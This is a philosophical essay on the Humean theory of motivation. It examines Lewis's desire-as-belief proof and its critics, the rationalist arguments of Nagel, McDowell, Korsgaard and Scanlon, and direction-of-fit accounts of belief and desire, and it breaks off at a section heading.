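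The thesis is about rational people, since actual people sometimes fail to want what they think good. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, point out that a Humean could therefore accept it. Smith, for example, allows that rationality may require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs. If the thesis is incoherent, a Humean who requires rational desires to match beliefs exactly has the same problem as the anti-Humean.

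### Credence and value

Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational belief and choice. A person's credence in a proposition A, written C(A), is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident she is that A is true. Her conditional credence C(B|A) is her confidence in B supposing that A is true, and equals C(A and B) divided by C(A). If she learns A and nothing else, her new credence in B should be her old C(B|A).

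V(A) measures how much she values A. It is an average of the values of the different ways in which A could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if A were true:

V(A) = V(A and E₁) × C(E₁|A) + V(A and E₂) × C(E₂|A) + …

Here E₁, E₂ and so on are possibilities, exactly one of which is true. For example, suppose catching the number 12 bus has a value of 1 for the niece if it runs on time and 0.5 if it runs late. If she thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of running on time, catching it has a value of 0.9 for her.

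Lewis wrote A°, pronounced "A-halo", for the proposition that A would be good. The desire-as-belief thesis then says that, for every proposition A and every rational person,

V(A) = C(A°).

### The contradiction

Lewis gave the simplest form of his argument in *Desire as belief II*, which first appeared in 1996:

1. V(A) = C(A°), whatever a rational person has learned.
2. Learning A does not change V(A).
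3. When she learns A, her credence in A° becomes C(A°|A), so by (1) V(A) must then equal C(A°|A).
4. Therefore, C(A°) = C(A°|A).
5. By the same reasoning, this must remain true whatever else she learns.
6. But she can learn things that make it false.

The second step follows because the formula for V(A) uses only credences conditional on A, and learning A doesn't change those. The step also assumes that the value of each fully specified possibility stays fixed. Lewis argued that it must, because a full specification includes what is good in that possibility. He asked how good it would be if pain were the only good thing and everyone were about to suffer agony for ever. He had to answer that it would be good, whatever he actually thought of pain, because the case stipulates that pain is good.

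To see how the equation in step 4 fails, let A be the proposition that the niece's aunt moves into sheltered housing. The niece has no idea whether her aunt will move or whether a move would be good, so she gives each of the four combinations a credence of 1/4. Then her aunt's doctor tells her only that her aunt is moving or ought to be. This is the proposition "A or A°", and it rules out the combination in which her aunt doesn't move and a move wouldn't be good.

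| | At first | After the doctor's remark | After she also learns that her aunt is moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves, and a move would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Moves, and a move would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Stays, and a move would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Stays, and a move would not be good | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **C(A°)** | **1/2** | **2/3** | **1/2** |

At first, C(A°) and C(A°|A) are both 1/2. After the doctor's remark, C(A°) is 2/3, but C(A°|A) is still 1/2, because the remark did not change the relative probabilities of the two combinations in which the aunt moves. According to the thesis, the niece now values the move at 2/3 and will value it at 1/2 once she learns that it is happening. But by step 2, learning this cannot change how much she values it.

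The two numbers differ because C(A°) depends partly on possibilities in which the aunt stays put, while V(A) does not. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that replacing the equation with a looser relation, such as near-equality or proportionality, does not help, because the gap can be large. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, use different evidence, which in this example would be that the aunt is not both moving and right to move. After hearing that, the niece would have a credence of 1/3 that a move would be good, but 0 that it would be good given that her aunt is moving.

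Lewis's 1988 proof is more general and uses evidence that shifts someone's credences without making her certain of anything. Suppose the niece only half hears the doctor, so that her credence in "A or A°" rises from 3/4 to some number x that is less than 1. Her credence in A° becomes 2x/3. If a move has a value of 1 when it is good and 0 when it is not, then V(A) is x/3 divided by 2x/3, which is 1/2 whatever x is. So V(A) and C(A°) are equal only when x is 3/4, as it was before the doctor spoke. In general, C(A°) is a linear function of the shift, while V(A) is a ratio of two linear functions. Except in trivial cases, some shift will therefore make them unequal. Lewis later called this proof "needlessly complicated".

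### Welcome news and what one wants

V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be, which can differ from how much one wants A. Suppose the aunt is so contrary that she usually moves house only when she would be better off staying. The niece is fairly sure that a move would be good. But if she heard her aunt was moving, she would suspect the move was a mistake, so the news would worry her. She might want her aunt to move all the same.

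Causal decision theory handles such cases by weighing outcomes according to what A would cause, not what A is evidence for. Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), suggest that a defender of desire-as-belief could measure desire this way. Learning A can then change how much someone values A, so step 2 of Lewis's argument fails.

Lewis was a causal decision theorist, but he thought that the causal formula measures which act to choose and Jeffrey's formula measures how desirable an act is. The two formulas rank the acts differently in Newcomb's problem. A closed box contains a million dollars if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to also take a second box, which contains a smaller sum. News that you had taken only the closed box would be excellent, but taking both cannot change what is already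 inside. Lewis thought that you should take both boxes, although taking one is more desirable. It does seem odd that someone could want, all things considered, to do something entirely in her power and yet be rational in doing the opposite.

Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that the contradiction returns on most versions of causal decision theory. If someone already knows how everything depends causally on A, both formulas give her the same value for A, and the same contradiction arises when she learns "A or A°". One version escapes, but Williams thinks it gives terrible advice. He imagines a game in which the devil has you flip a coin a great many times. If every flip lands heads, you go to hell, and otherwise you win two Smarties. You get one Smartie for refusing to play. On some theories of "if", it is true that the coin wouldn't land heads every time if you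 played, so this version gives no weight to the risk of hell and recommends playing.

Williams's main argument is less convincing. It requires someone who knows everything a move would bring about but is unsure whether the move would be good. No such person can exist if knowing everything the move would bring about includes knowing whether it would bring about something good. Byrne and Hájek's reply to Lewis may therefore work.

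### Degrees of goodness

Even if it does, the thesis fails for a simpler reason. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that you are out sailing when your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann and that it would be good to save both. You think saving both is about twice as desirable as saving only one. But if desirability equals credence in goodness, your credence that it would be good to save both would have to be nearly 2, and credences cannot exceed 1.

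A defender could use less extreme numbers. If you are 90 per cent sure that it would be good to save Ann and 95 per cent sure that it would be good to save both Ann and Bob, then on the defender's view saving both is only slightly more desirable than saving Ann alone. Yet after pulling Ann out, you would go to great trouble to save Bob. Lowering your credence that saving Ann would be good doesn't help either. If six friends were in the water, your credence that it would be good to save any particular one could be no higher than one in six.

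This example seems to me a more persuasive objection than Lewis's proof, because it doesn't depend on how people should respond to evidence and it works under either kind of decision theory. The mistake in the thesis is to confuse how sure someone is that a thing is good with how good she thinks it is. Lewis considered a version with degrees of goodness and argued against it in a similar way to the simple version.

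In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposes that a rational person desires a thing to the degree that she expects good from it. Let Gᵢ be the proposition that the world is good to degree i. Then V(A) is the sum, over all degrees i, of i × C(Gᵢ|A). Saving both friends makes very high degrees of goodness more likely than saving one does, so it is more desirable, as it should be.

Broome's thesis is consistent with decision theory, but mainly because it is such a weak claim. Bradley and Stefánsson show that it follows from Jeffrey's formula once each possible world has a degree of goodness that matches its value. Broome says that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. They will still disagree about whether people's desires determine how good a world is.

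Broome also denies that the conditional credences in his formula amount to a belief that A is good to some degree. Lewis argued in 1976 that no proposition can have a probability that always equals a given conditional probability. If so, then on Broome's view someone's beliefs may determine how much she wants A, but her wanting A is not a belief in any one proposition. This more modest thesis may also face a problem, since *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* argues that it is consistent with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

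Huw Price had already suggested a conditional version in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989). He replaced C(A°) with C(A°|A), so that the niece values her aunt's move according to how likely it is to be good *if it happens*. This probability is 1/2 both before and after the doctor's remark, so no contradiction arises.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, reconstructs Lewis's answer to Price. Lewis thought that Price's formula amounts to V(A) = C(G|A), where G says that something objectively good happens. He didn't try to refute the formula, but said it was not the right form of anti-Humeanism. It implies that rational people with the same initial credences and the same evidence have the same desires, whereas the anti-Humean Lewis had in mind was supposed to allow that their desires might differ.

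Lewis's answer does not rule out a serious anti-Humean view. This view resembles that of Smith's "desire-rationalist", except that the required background desire is that good things happen. But a supporter of the Humean theory of motivation can accept this view, because people would still be acting on a desire.

Campbell also objects to Lewis's original proof. He argues that if desire-as-belief is true, C(A°) must always equal the conditional credence that something good happens given A. A person's credences could then never be spread over the four combinations in the way Lewis assumed. Even if so, Lewis's 1976 result implies that no proposition A° could meet this condition, so the thesis would fail anyway. Campbell acknowledges this and replies that the 1976 result is disputed.

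### Whether "good" means the same for everyone

Lewis's proof also assumes that A° is the same proposition before and after someone changes her mind, but Hájek and Pettit suggest that it might not be. G. E. Moore described a view on which "this is good" means "I approve of this", so which proposition the sentence expresses depends on the speaker. If A° varies with the niece's credences and values, it could change when she hears the doctor's remark, so that her credence in the new proposition is 1/2 and matches V(A) after all.

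Lewis had foreseen this reply and called it too easy. If we may pick a new proposition each time, we can find a proposition in which the person has the right credence for almost any strength of desire, but nothing makes it the proposition that A is *good*. A second problem is that when the niece says a move would be good and her sister says it wouldn't, they seem to contradict each other, but on Moore's view each is only reporting her own attitude. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume they are alike will take a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has made a mistake. That explains why the sisters would keep talking, but not why they seem to contradict each other.

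Hájek and Pettit's example of "right" is more convincing. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, hold that the right act is the one with the best expected results from the agent's own point of view. What is right for someone then depends on her credences, and no one invented this meaning of the word to escape Lewis's proof.

They concede, however, that their reply may be compatible with the spirit of Hume's view, since he presumably meant that desires are distinct from beliefs about the world outside our desires. If the niece's belief that a move would be good is only a belief that she approves of it, a Humean has little reason to object to that belief always accompanying a desire.

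### The assumptions about evidence and value

The doctor's remark mixes fact and value, because it is partly about what the aunt is doing and partly about what she ought to do. Bradley and List separate the two by applying the desire-as-belief thesis only to factual propositions. They also assume that a person's credences about facts are independent of her credences about values, and that she learns only facts. C(A°) and C(A°|A) then stay equal, and the contradiction disappears.

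Making credences about values independent of credences about facts has a serious drawback, because no factual discovery could then change the niece's confidence that a move would be good. She could learn that the new flat is damp and up four flights of stairs, and C(A°) would stay the same. Bradley and List think the independence thesis is least objectionable when it applies only to complete descriptions of the facts, which leave no such discoveries to make. But people's ordinary desires are for things like flats and visits, so a thesis restricted in this way doesn't apply to them.

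Williams similarly doubts that every proposition could be all that a rational person learns. This doubt may be right in general, but people often say things like "either she's moving or she ought to be", and it would be strange if nobody could rationally believe them.

Bradley and List also suggest denying Lewis's assumption that learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. If the aunt is a good judge of her own interests, the news that she is moving is evidence that a move would be good, so the niece may well come to value it more. Bradley and Stefánsson go further and argue that Jeffrey's own theory contradicts the assumption. On the usual interpretation, something already certain is no news and has a neutral value. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, hearing that you will is hardly exciting. As the niece becomes certain that her aunt is moving, the value of the move should therefore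 approach neutral, however good she thinks it is.

They are right about the usual interpretation, but I doubt that this rescues the simple thesis. The value changes because Jeffrey resets the neutral point after each discovery, and resetting it doesn't alter which possibilities the niece prefers. Besides, as Bradley and Stefánsson note in discussing Ann and Bob, the desire-as-belief thesis fixes the scale by giving the certainly bad a value of 0 and the certainly good a value of 1. A defender of the thesis cannot both fix the scale this way and reset it whenever someone learns something.

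Their own solution keeps degrees of goodness and lets the propositions about goodness change as a person's values change, so it faces some of the same questions as Hájek and Pettit's.

### Identity and causation

Lewis argued against a fixed, quantitative link between wanting A and believing that A would be good. If his proof or the example of Ann and Bob succeeds, the strength of a desire is not simply a degree of belief in goodness. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that any belief could go with any desire, because a looser link might still hold, or an exact one of another kind, such as Broome's.

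The proof also does not show that beliefs cannot *cause* desires. If the niece's conviction that she ought to visit her aunt produces a desire to go, the desire need not be as strong as the conviction, and later evidence might affect one and not the other. Broome describes the anti-Humean as someone who thinks that some desires result from beliefs alone, and a person can think this while accepting everything Lewis proved.

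## The rationalist case that reasoning can create a motive

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that beliefs alone can produce desires. He wanted to show that someone who ignores another person's pain is making a mistake in reasoning as well as being unkind. If beliefs about pain could move only people who already cared, a callous person might do nothing without making that mistake.

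### Motivated and unmotivated desires

Nagel distinguished unmotivated desires, which simply come over us, from motivated desires, which we have because of reasoning or deliberation. Hunger has a cause, lack of food, but it is unmotivated because nobody arrives at it by thinking. In an example from Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, a pang of hunger and the belief that there is no food in the house lead to a desire to go shopping. That desire is motivated, but it depends on hunger. Nagel asked whether a motivated desire *always* depends on an unmotivated one.

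A Humean might argue that some desire must lie behind every action. If the niece deliberately visits her aunt to keep her company, then she wants to keep her company. Nagel agreed, but he thought that this follows merely from the fact that she is pursuing that goal. On his view, her desire is "only a logically necessary condition" of her beliefs moving her, and need not have helped to cause her action. He therefore accepted claim (1), that action needs a desire, but in a sense that gives the Humean view very little support. He argued against (2), that belief alone never suffices, and (4), that reasoning cannot produce a new intrinsic desire unless it starts from a desire.

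Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, replies that every son, by definition, has had parents, but nobody infers that parents play no part in causing sons. Similarly, the niece's desire may follow logically from a description of what she did and still have caused her to get on the bus. This is a good reply, so Nagel's passage does not show that beliefs ever move people without the help of a desire. At most, it shows that Humeans can't prove their theory just by pointing out that people want what they deliberately pursue, and even that assumes that "desire" doesn't already mean a kind of cause.

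Pigden suspects that "desire" does mean a kind of cause, and surveyed 65 first-year students at Oxford Brookes University in England and 74 at Otago in New Zealand. In one question, Alice flips a switch, believing that this will turn on the light. Asked whether a desire for light caused her to flip it, 72 per cent said yes at Oxford Brookes and 89 per cent at Otago. In another, two traffic police officers both think it wrong to take bribes, but one takes a bribe and the other doesn't. Fewer students, 66 and 71 per cent, agreed that the relative strength of each officer's desires for money and to do their duty caused what they did. The survey is decent evidence that people ordinarily think of desires as causes, but weaker evidence about the niece. The question about duty got the fewest yeses, and a student who thinks that desires are causes can think that beliefs are too.

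### Nagel's prudence argument

Nagel's positive case begins with prudence. One of his examples is learning Italian for a future trip. Suppose a woman will spend next summer in Rome and will want to talk to people there. At the moment she has no wish to speak Italian and finds the verbs tedious, but she enrols in an evening class because she will need it. Nagel's argument can be put like this:

1. Next summer she will have a reason to speak Italian.
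2. Reasons are not tied to a date. If she will have a reason to do something, she already has a reason to prepare for it.
3. Seeing that she has a reason can move a rational person.
4. Therefore, her belief about next summer can move her now, without the help of a present desire.

Nagel defended the second premise by appealing to how people think of themselves. The woman regards herself as one person who lasts through time, and the present as one stage of her life among others. If she knew that she would need Italian next summer and saw no reason to do anything about it, she would be treating her future self as someone else.

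Nagel also described the reverse case. A man suddenly wants to become a policeman on his thirty-fifth birthday, although he doesn't expect to want this when the day comes or to have any other reason for it. If present desires gave people reasons, he would have a reason to start preparing. Nagel thought he should treat the desire as a nervous symptom and get rid of it. This is an objection to a theory of normative reasons, not to the Humean theory of motivation, since people can act on silly desires. Derek Parfit made the related objection that desire-based theories cannot explain why future reasons have authority now, and Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit was partly right.

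Smith answers Nagel by saying that a future want gives someone a normative reason to prepare, but not a motivating one. Gibbons (2009), in *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, gives a counterexample. Suppose you go to the shop tonight because you believe you will want milk tomorrow, though you don't want any now. You then wake up with a stomach bug and can't face milk. For Smith, a normative reason is a fact about what would be desirable, and buying the milk wasn't desirable. The trip was still sensible, because you believed you would want the milk. If a belief that makes an action reasonable can be a motivating reason, then (2) is false.

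A Humean does better to say that the woman learning Italian has a general concern for her own future. This standing desire combines with her belief that she will need Italian to produce a desire to enrol. Pigden, like Smith, connects a desire with many dispositions, which suggests a way to test whether the concern explains her enrolling or only redescribes it. If she has the concern, she should also be inclined to see a dentist, pay into a pension, and buy a textbook if the class is full. If her enrolling were the only evidence of the concern, citing it would not explain why she enrolled.

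Most people would pass this test, so the Humean answer is more than a relabelling. However, Nagel expects the same pattern, because he thinks rational people respond to future reasons in general. He wrote of general desires that "embody our acceptance of the principles of practical reason". In *Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter of the same book, Piper considers this far too large a concession to the Humean. It does bring the two sides close together, since both can say the woman has a general concern for her future. Nagel thinks reason requires this concern of everyone, while a Humean thinks it is just a desire nearly everyone happens to have.

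To refute (4), Nagel would need an example of someone who had no concern for her future and acquired it by reasoning. The woman learning Italian may have been concerned about her future all along.

### McDowell on seeing what to do

John McDowell extended Nagel's point to morality in "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978), which was partly a reply to Philippa Foot. Foot had compared moral requirements to the rules of a club, which give reasons only to its members, and thought that moral reasons likewise depend on people's deep concerns. In McDowell's view, a virtuous person doesn't need a desire in order to have a reason. *Categorical Moral Requirements* (Bakhurst 2022) explains that she sees some feature of her situation as calling for a response. If her words have embarrassed someone, for example, she sees his embarrassment as a reason to apologise. We can say that she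 wanted to apologise, but only because we take her to have acted for that reason, so the desire is not a further part of the explanation.

If McDowell is right, (2) is false, because her view of the situation was enough to move her. Claim (3), that beliefs and desires are separable, is also false. A man who shrugs at the same person's embarrassment has failed to see what the situation calls for, so he lacks her view of the situation, not merely a desire.

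The best Humean answer is that she noticed the embarrassment because she already cared about other people. Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, compares a hungry person who sees ripe strawberries with a kind person who sees a pedestrian with a broken leg. The hungry person thinks about buying the strawberries, the kind person thinks about calling an ambulance, and both get impatient with delays. Someone who is full may ignore the strawberries, and someone callous may ignore the pedestrian or think of robbing him. Since desire explains what stands out to hungry people, it probably explains what stands out to kind people too.

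This comparison shows that the standing concern is more than a relabelling, because the concern explains what she noticed as well as what she did. McDowell could reply that anyone who sees something as urgent will be impatient about delays, whatever made her see it that way. A paramedic at the end of a double shift is a harder case for him. She believes, as she would have that morning, that the pedestrian is in pain and that she ought to help him, but she feels no inclination to do it. McDowell has to say that her view of the situation has changed. Perhaps it has, but if his only evidence is her lack of motivation, he is protecting his theory in the same way as a Humean who infers a desire from a single action.

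The only argument Pigden could find in McDowell's paper for the claim that beliefs can motivate by themselves was Nagel's. In *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons*, Cadilha (2019) finds McDowell's picture of practical reasoning unrealistic both philosophically and empirically.

### Korsgaard on scepticism about practical reason

In *Skepticism about practical reason*, Korsgaard (1986) distinguishes two doubts about reason rather than looking for an action that no desire explains. Content scepticism is doubt that reason alone can tell us what to do, and motivational scepticism is doubt that it can move us to do it. Humeans often treat motivational scepticism as an independent argument. They say that even if reason told everyone to visit sick aunts, some people would remain unmoved, and that a consideration that cannot move someone gives him no reason to act.

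Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, sets out Korsgaard's reply:

1. A reason for action must be capable of motivating people *in so far as they are rational*.
2. People are not always rational, since rage, grief or illness can stop a reason from moving them.
3. So if a man feels no inclination to visit his aunt, either he has no reason to go or he is being irrational.
4. To know which, we have to know what reason requires of him.
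5. Therefore, motivational scepticism has no force apart from content scepticism.

Korsgaard points out that people can fail to respond even to reasoning about means. Suppose a man wants to keep his teeth and knows that a filling would save one, but he is too depressed to feel inclined to make an appointment. Korsgaard calls failures like this "true irrationality". We can also imagine a creature that is good at working out means to its ends but is never moved to take them. So even means-end reasoning moves us only if we have a capacity to respond to it, and it is not obvious that this capacity must be limited to reasoning about means.

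Korsgaard argues against one way of defending (4). To refute (4) itself, she would still have to show that reason requires more of us than taking the means to our ends.

Russell objects that Korsgaard has not explained how reasoning moves anyone to act. He imagines a theory that flames ignite things because they are hot, and someone who replies that cold flames ignite things too. Asked how, this person answers that anything cold flames fail to ignite isn't flammable or is too damp. Russell thinks Korsgaard's answer is evasive in the same way, because she says that people who don't respond to reasons are not being rational but doesn't explain how reasons move the people who do respond.

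Russell is right that this is a separate question. But Humeans must also explain how thirst can get someone to put a coin in a vending machine, which Nagel thought mysterious. Finlay answers in *Motivation to the Means* that wanting a soda partly consists in being motivated to do whatever one believes will get it. On this view, if the man with the bad tooth really wants to save his teeth, he must have some motivation to see the dentist, however weak.

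This answers Nagel, but only by saying what it is to want something. If that is enough, it seems unfair to criticise Korsgaard for only saying what it is to be rational. The Humean's remaining advantage is that everyone agrees that desires move people, while Korsgaard's opponents deny that pure reason does. Korsgaard had also challenged the Humean claim to a special connection between reasons and motivation, which Hubin (1999) defends in *What's special about humeanism*.

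Bernard Williams argued that reasons must connect with something already in a person's "subjective motivational set". Korsgaard replied that every rational being's set might include a capacity to respond to pure reason. A Humean could accept that everyone can respond to reasons and call this capacity a standing desire to be reasonable. But that would only relabel the capacity unless it also behaved like a desire, for example by making people uneasy about their own unreasonableness.

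### Scanlon on seeing something as a reason

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon questioned whether desire explains much even in ordinary cases. A thirsty man has a dry throat, believes that a drink would feel good, and takes this to be a reason to drink. Scanlon thought that the last of these motivates him. Without it, he might be like Quinn's man, who turns on every radio but sees nothing good about having them on. Smith's *Scanlon on Desire and the Explanation of Action* reports Scanlon's conclusion that a desire distinct from seeing something as a reason plays almost no role in explaining action. This threatens (1) if the desire that action needs is supposed to be a separate state, and (2) if seeing a reason is a kind of belief.

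Scanlon is probably right that most adult desires involve seeing something as a reason. But a hungry cat wants food without any view about reasons, and Davidson describes a man who had a yen to drink paint but never thought it was a good idea. People can also see a reason for what they do but be moved by something else. The man who walked home past his former girlfriend's flat saw the trees as a reason to go that way, but they probably weren't what moved him.

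Humeans can explain why people sometimes act on the reasons they see by attributing to them a standing desire to do whatever they have reason to do. If the niece and her sister see the same reason to visit, this desire would explain why only the niece goes. But if the only evidence for the desire is that she went, it explains no more than Scanlon's claim that her sister is being irrational.

### The burden of proof from everyday explanations

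When Charlie Crist was governor of Florida, he proposed a pardon for the singer Jim Morrison, who had allegedly behaved lewdly at a concert in Miami in 1969. His reason was that "I just think it's the right thing to do". In his 2013 paper, May argues that remarks like this put the burden of proof on Humeans:

1. People often explain an action by citing only a belief that it was right.
2. We should take ordinary explanations literally unless we have a good reason not to.
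3. Humeans have to add an earlier desire, such as a desire to do whatever is right.
4. Their reasons for adding it, such as simplicity and the idea that action needs a goal, are not good enough.
5. Therefore, we should presume that such beliefs can produce new desires by themselves.

May attacks (4), not (1). He accepts that Crist wanted to pardon Morrison by the time he acted, but thinks Crist's moral belief alone could have produced this desire.

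But everyday explanations often leave out an obvious desire, as Davidson's sailor did. Humeans can accept Crist's explanation, since he would presumably have agreed that he wanted to do the right thing. May compares Humeans to psychological egoists, who think that every ultimate desire is selfish and who also have to explain away appearances. The comparison is unfair because Humeans can accept Crist's stated aim, whereas egoists say he really wanted something else.

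Gibbons makes a better point for the rationalist. Whether believing that it is raining makes it reasonable to take an umbrella depends on the person's other mental states. A man who enjoys getting wet can sensibly leave his at home. But if the niece concludes that she ought, all things considered, to visit her aunt, it is hard to think of a desire whose absence would make it sensible to stay home. Her belief seems to make going reasonable without help from a desire. A Humean such as Smith can accept this and still say that a desire moves her when she goes.

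The philosopher James Lenman objects that if a belief produced a new desire without any earlier desire connecting them, this would be as hard to understand as someone wanting to put parsley on the moon because he has learned that there is none there. May replies that believing an action is right shows what someone saw in doing it, whereas believing that the moon has no parsley doesn't. This reply is fair, because Lenman's example shows only that some beliefs need a desire before they can make sense of an action.

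If a person needs a standing desire to do right to get from believing "I ought to visit" to wanting to visit, she may also seem to need something further to get from that desire and belief to wanting to visit. Nagel compared the temptation to put a desire behind every motive to the temptation to put a belief behind every inference. Lewis Carroll had shown that the second temptation leads to a regress, in a story about a tortoise that accepts the premises of an argument but keeps demanding another premise before it will accept the conclusion. Finlay's account lets the Humean stop the regress, because wanting to do right would already include some motivation to visit. But May thinks the rationalist can stop one step sooner, because a rational person may simply be disposed to want to do what she believes she ought to do, without a further desire to do whatever is right.

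The standing desire and the bare disposition should have different effects. Someone who wants to do whatever is right has a motive to find out what that is, so she should wonder about her duties, worry when she can't tell what they are, and feel relieved when the answer is clear. A bare disposition would have no effect until she reached a conclusion. Some people do worry in this way, and the desire the Humean attributes to them explains more about them than the disposition does. Others hardly think about morality until they meet an argument they can't answer, and then act on its conclusion to their own disadvantage. Unless the Humean can find some other sign that these people have a standing desire to do right, attributing one to them only redescribes what they did.

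## Whether direction of fit separates beliefs from desires

If Smith's argument works, the rationalist is wrong about what kind of state can motivate action. The niece's belief that she ought to visit her aunt might produce a desire, but it could not motivate her without one. The argument depends on Smith's definition of the two directions of fit. On this definition, a belief that p tends to disappear when its holder has a perception with the content that not p, while a desire that p tends to endure and moves its holder to act.

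### A definition that is either circular or false

In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) argue that Smith's definition of belief is either circular or false, depending on what he means by perception. If perceiving that a road is wet includes believing that it is wet, Smith has said only that beliefs tend to give way to contrary beliefs, which uses the idea of belief to explain what a belief is. If it means only that the road looks wet, the definition is false, because a dry road often seems to have puddles on it on a hot day, and an experienced driver has no tendency to stop believing that it is dry.

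They add cases in which beliefs outlast contrary appearances, and one in which a desire fades. Fred is sure that it won't rain, and stays sure even when he sees enormous black clouds coming and agrees that it looks like rain. Nicole grants that the existence of evil makes it look as though there is no God, but still believes in God. Jim won't let any appearance shake his belief that 2 + 2 = 4. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but her support fades whenever they start losing. Smith's definition seems to imply that Fred and Nicole only wish for what they say they believe, and that Sue only believes that the 49ers will win and doesn't want them to.

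Fred's case is the weakest of these, since the clouds may have slightly reduced his confidence, and Sue's is stronger. Someone might object that she really wants to be on the winning side, but Sobel and Copp answer that she can get this only by backing a particular team, and that while she backs the 49ers she wants them to win. Smith had suggested that some awkward desires show up in a willingness to buy lottery tickets with the desired thing as the prize. This doesn't help with Sue, because a lottery can't award her team a win over its opponents.

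A defender of Smith can stress the words "tends to". Sugar tends to dissolve in water, and it keeps this tendency even when the water is too saturated for it to dissolve. Perhaps the driver's belief also tends to disappear when the road looks wet, but something prevents it. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, rejects this defence. He imagines drawing two lines on the board, measuring them to check that they are equal, and then adding the marks that create the Müller-Lyer illusion, so that one line looks longer. He still believes they are equal, and he sees no reason to think this belief has any tendency to disappear.

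This is premature. If Law hadn't measured the lines, he would have trusted his eyes, so his memory of measuring them could be what blocks the tendency. But Smith has trouble specifying what blocks it. Law's belief survives because he believes that the lines only look unequal, and the driver's survives because she believes that the puddles are an illusion. A definition that mentions these beliefs is circular again.

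Sobel and Copp try two more repairs on Smith's behalf. The first requires the perception to count as evidence that not p. But the perception will change the mind only of someone who takes it as evidence, and taking it as evidence is a belief. The second replaces the perception with *any* state whose content is that not p. Desires seem to survive both contrary beliefs and contrary desires, so beliefs might be the only states that a contrary state can remove. But contrary states can also remove intentions and desires. A new desire not to visit Paris can remove an intention to go, and someone who becomes content never to have seen Paris may stop wanting to see it.

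The circularity may matter less than it seems to. Functionalists hope to explain beliefs and desires together, by describing how they typically affect each other and behaviour, much as we can explain buyers and sellers together by describing a sale. Sobel and Copp leave room for a view of this kind, as long as it relies on many differences and not just on direction of fit. Smith himself says in a footnote that it is often better to speak directly about patterns of dispositions. But then he loses his quick proof that no belief can play the role of a desire. Describing what beliefs and desires typically do doesn't rule out a state that is both, just as describing what buyers and sellers typically do doesn't rule out a person who is both, such as an antique dealer.

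### Repairs by intention, norm and inference

Lloyd Humberstone proposed in 1992 that the difference lies in people's background intentions. *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (Frost 2012) explains that, on this proposal, someone who believes that p intends not to believe it if it is false, and someone who wants p intends that p come about, given that she wants it. This fits the driver, who intends to avoid false beliefs and not to believe whatever she seems to see.

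But people do not intend to satisfy all their desires. A man who has given up smoking can crave a cigarette and intend never to have another. Humberstone admitted that "intend" was too strong, but Frost complains that he didn't supply a better word. The proposal also explains direction of fit in terms of intentions, which already have a direction of fit. And a hungry cat wants food but presumably has no intentions about its own beliefs and desires.

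Other philosophers define the two directions by what ought to happen rather than by what tends to happen. This easily accommodates Fred, who ought to reconsider when he sees the clouds even if he won't. Nick Zangwill suggested that a state is a belief that p only if the perceptual experience that p would make the state rational, and a desire that p only if the state would by itself make it rational to intend to bring p about. Sobel and Copp think the appeal to perceptual experience brings their dilemma back. Seeing what look like puddles does not make it rational for the driver to think the road is wet unless she also believes she can trust her eyes.

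They also object that norms cannot make a state a belief. Murder is wrong because of other facts about the killings that count as murder. Similarly, they argue, beliefs ought to track the world because of what a belief is, namely taking something to be true. This objection has some force, but it isn't decisive, because rules do make some things what they are. A chess piece, for example, is a bishop because of how players may move it.

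*Changing direction on direction of fit* (Gregory 2012) criticises Smith's and Humberstone's accounts and defends a normative one. Its definition of desire, quoted in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* (Paar 2025), is roughly that a state is a desire that p if, when p is false, the state gives its holder a subjective reason to make p true. Davidson's man with a yen to drink paint is an awkward case for this definition, because it implies that he has some sort of reason to drink the paint.

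Smith has his own reason to avoid norms here. As Law notes, he wants to use belief and desire to explain what normative judgements are, so defining belief and desire in terms of norms would create another circularity. Gregory's account also wouldn't give Smith the conclusion he wants, because Gregory thinks that desires *are* beliefs. According to *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, wanting to do something is believing that one has a reason to do it. The two directions of fit are two roles, and a single state can play both. "Belief" and "desire" are then two names for that state, much as someone might call a penknife by different names depending on which of its tools she had in mind.

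Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, instead distinguishes beliefs from desires by their role in inference. People can assume something for the sake of argument, or pretend to be Harry Potter, without any pressure to stop because it is false. Yet assuming and pretending seem to belong with belief and not with desire. Archer compares the remark "The office door is shut" with the order "Shut the office door!" Given that Professor Smith is away if the door is shut, we can conclude from the remark that he is away, but not from the order, although both concern the door's being shut. Beliefs, assumptions and fantasies, like the remark, can serve as premises in ordinary valid arguments, whereas desires, like the order, cannot.

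This account correctly classifies Fred's conviction, Jim's arithmetic and even Sue's fickle support. But it classifies them by whether they can be true, and Sobel and Copp had already said that direction of fit was supposed to explain the difference between states that can be true and states that can't. Archer also deliberately separates an attitude's direction of fit from the question of when someone should revise it. The account therefore identifies which attitudes can be premises, but not which can motivate action.

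### Whether there are two opposite directions

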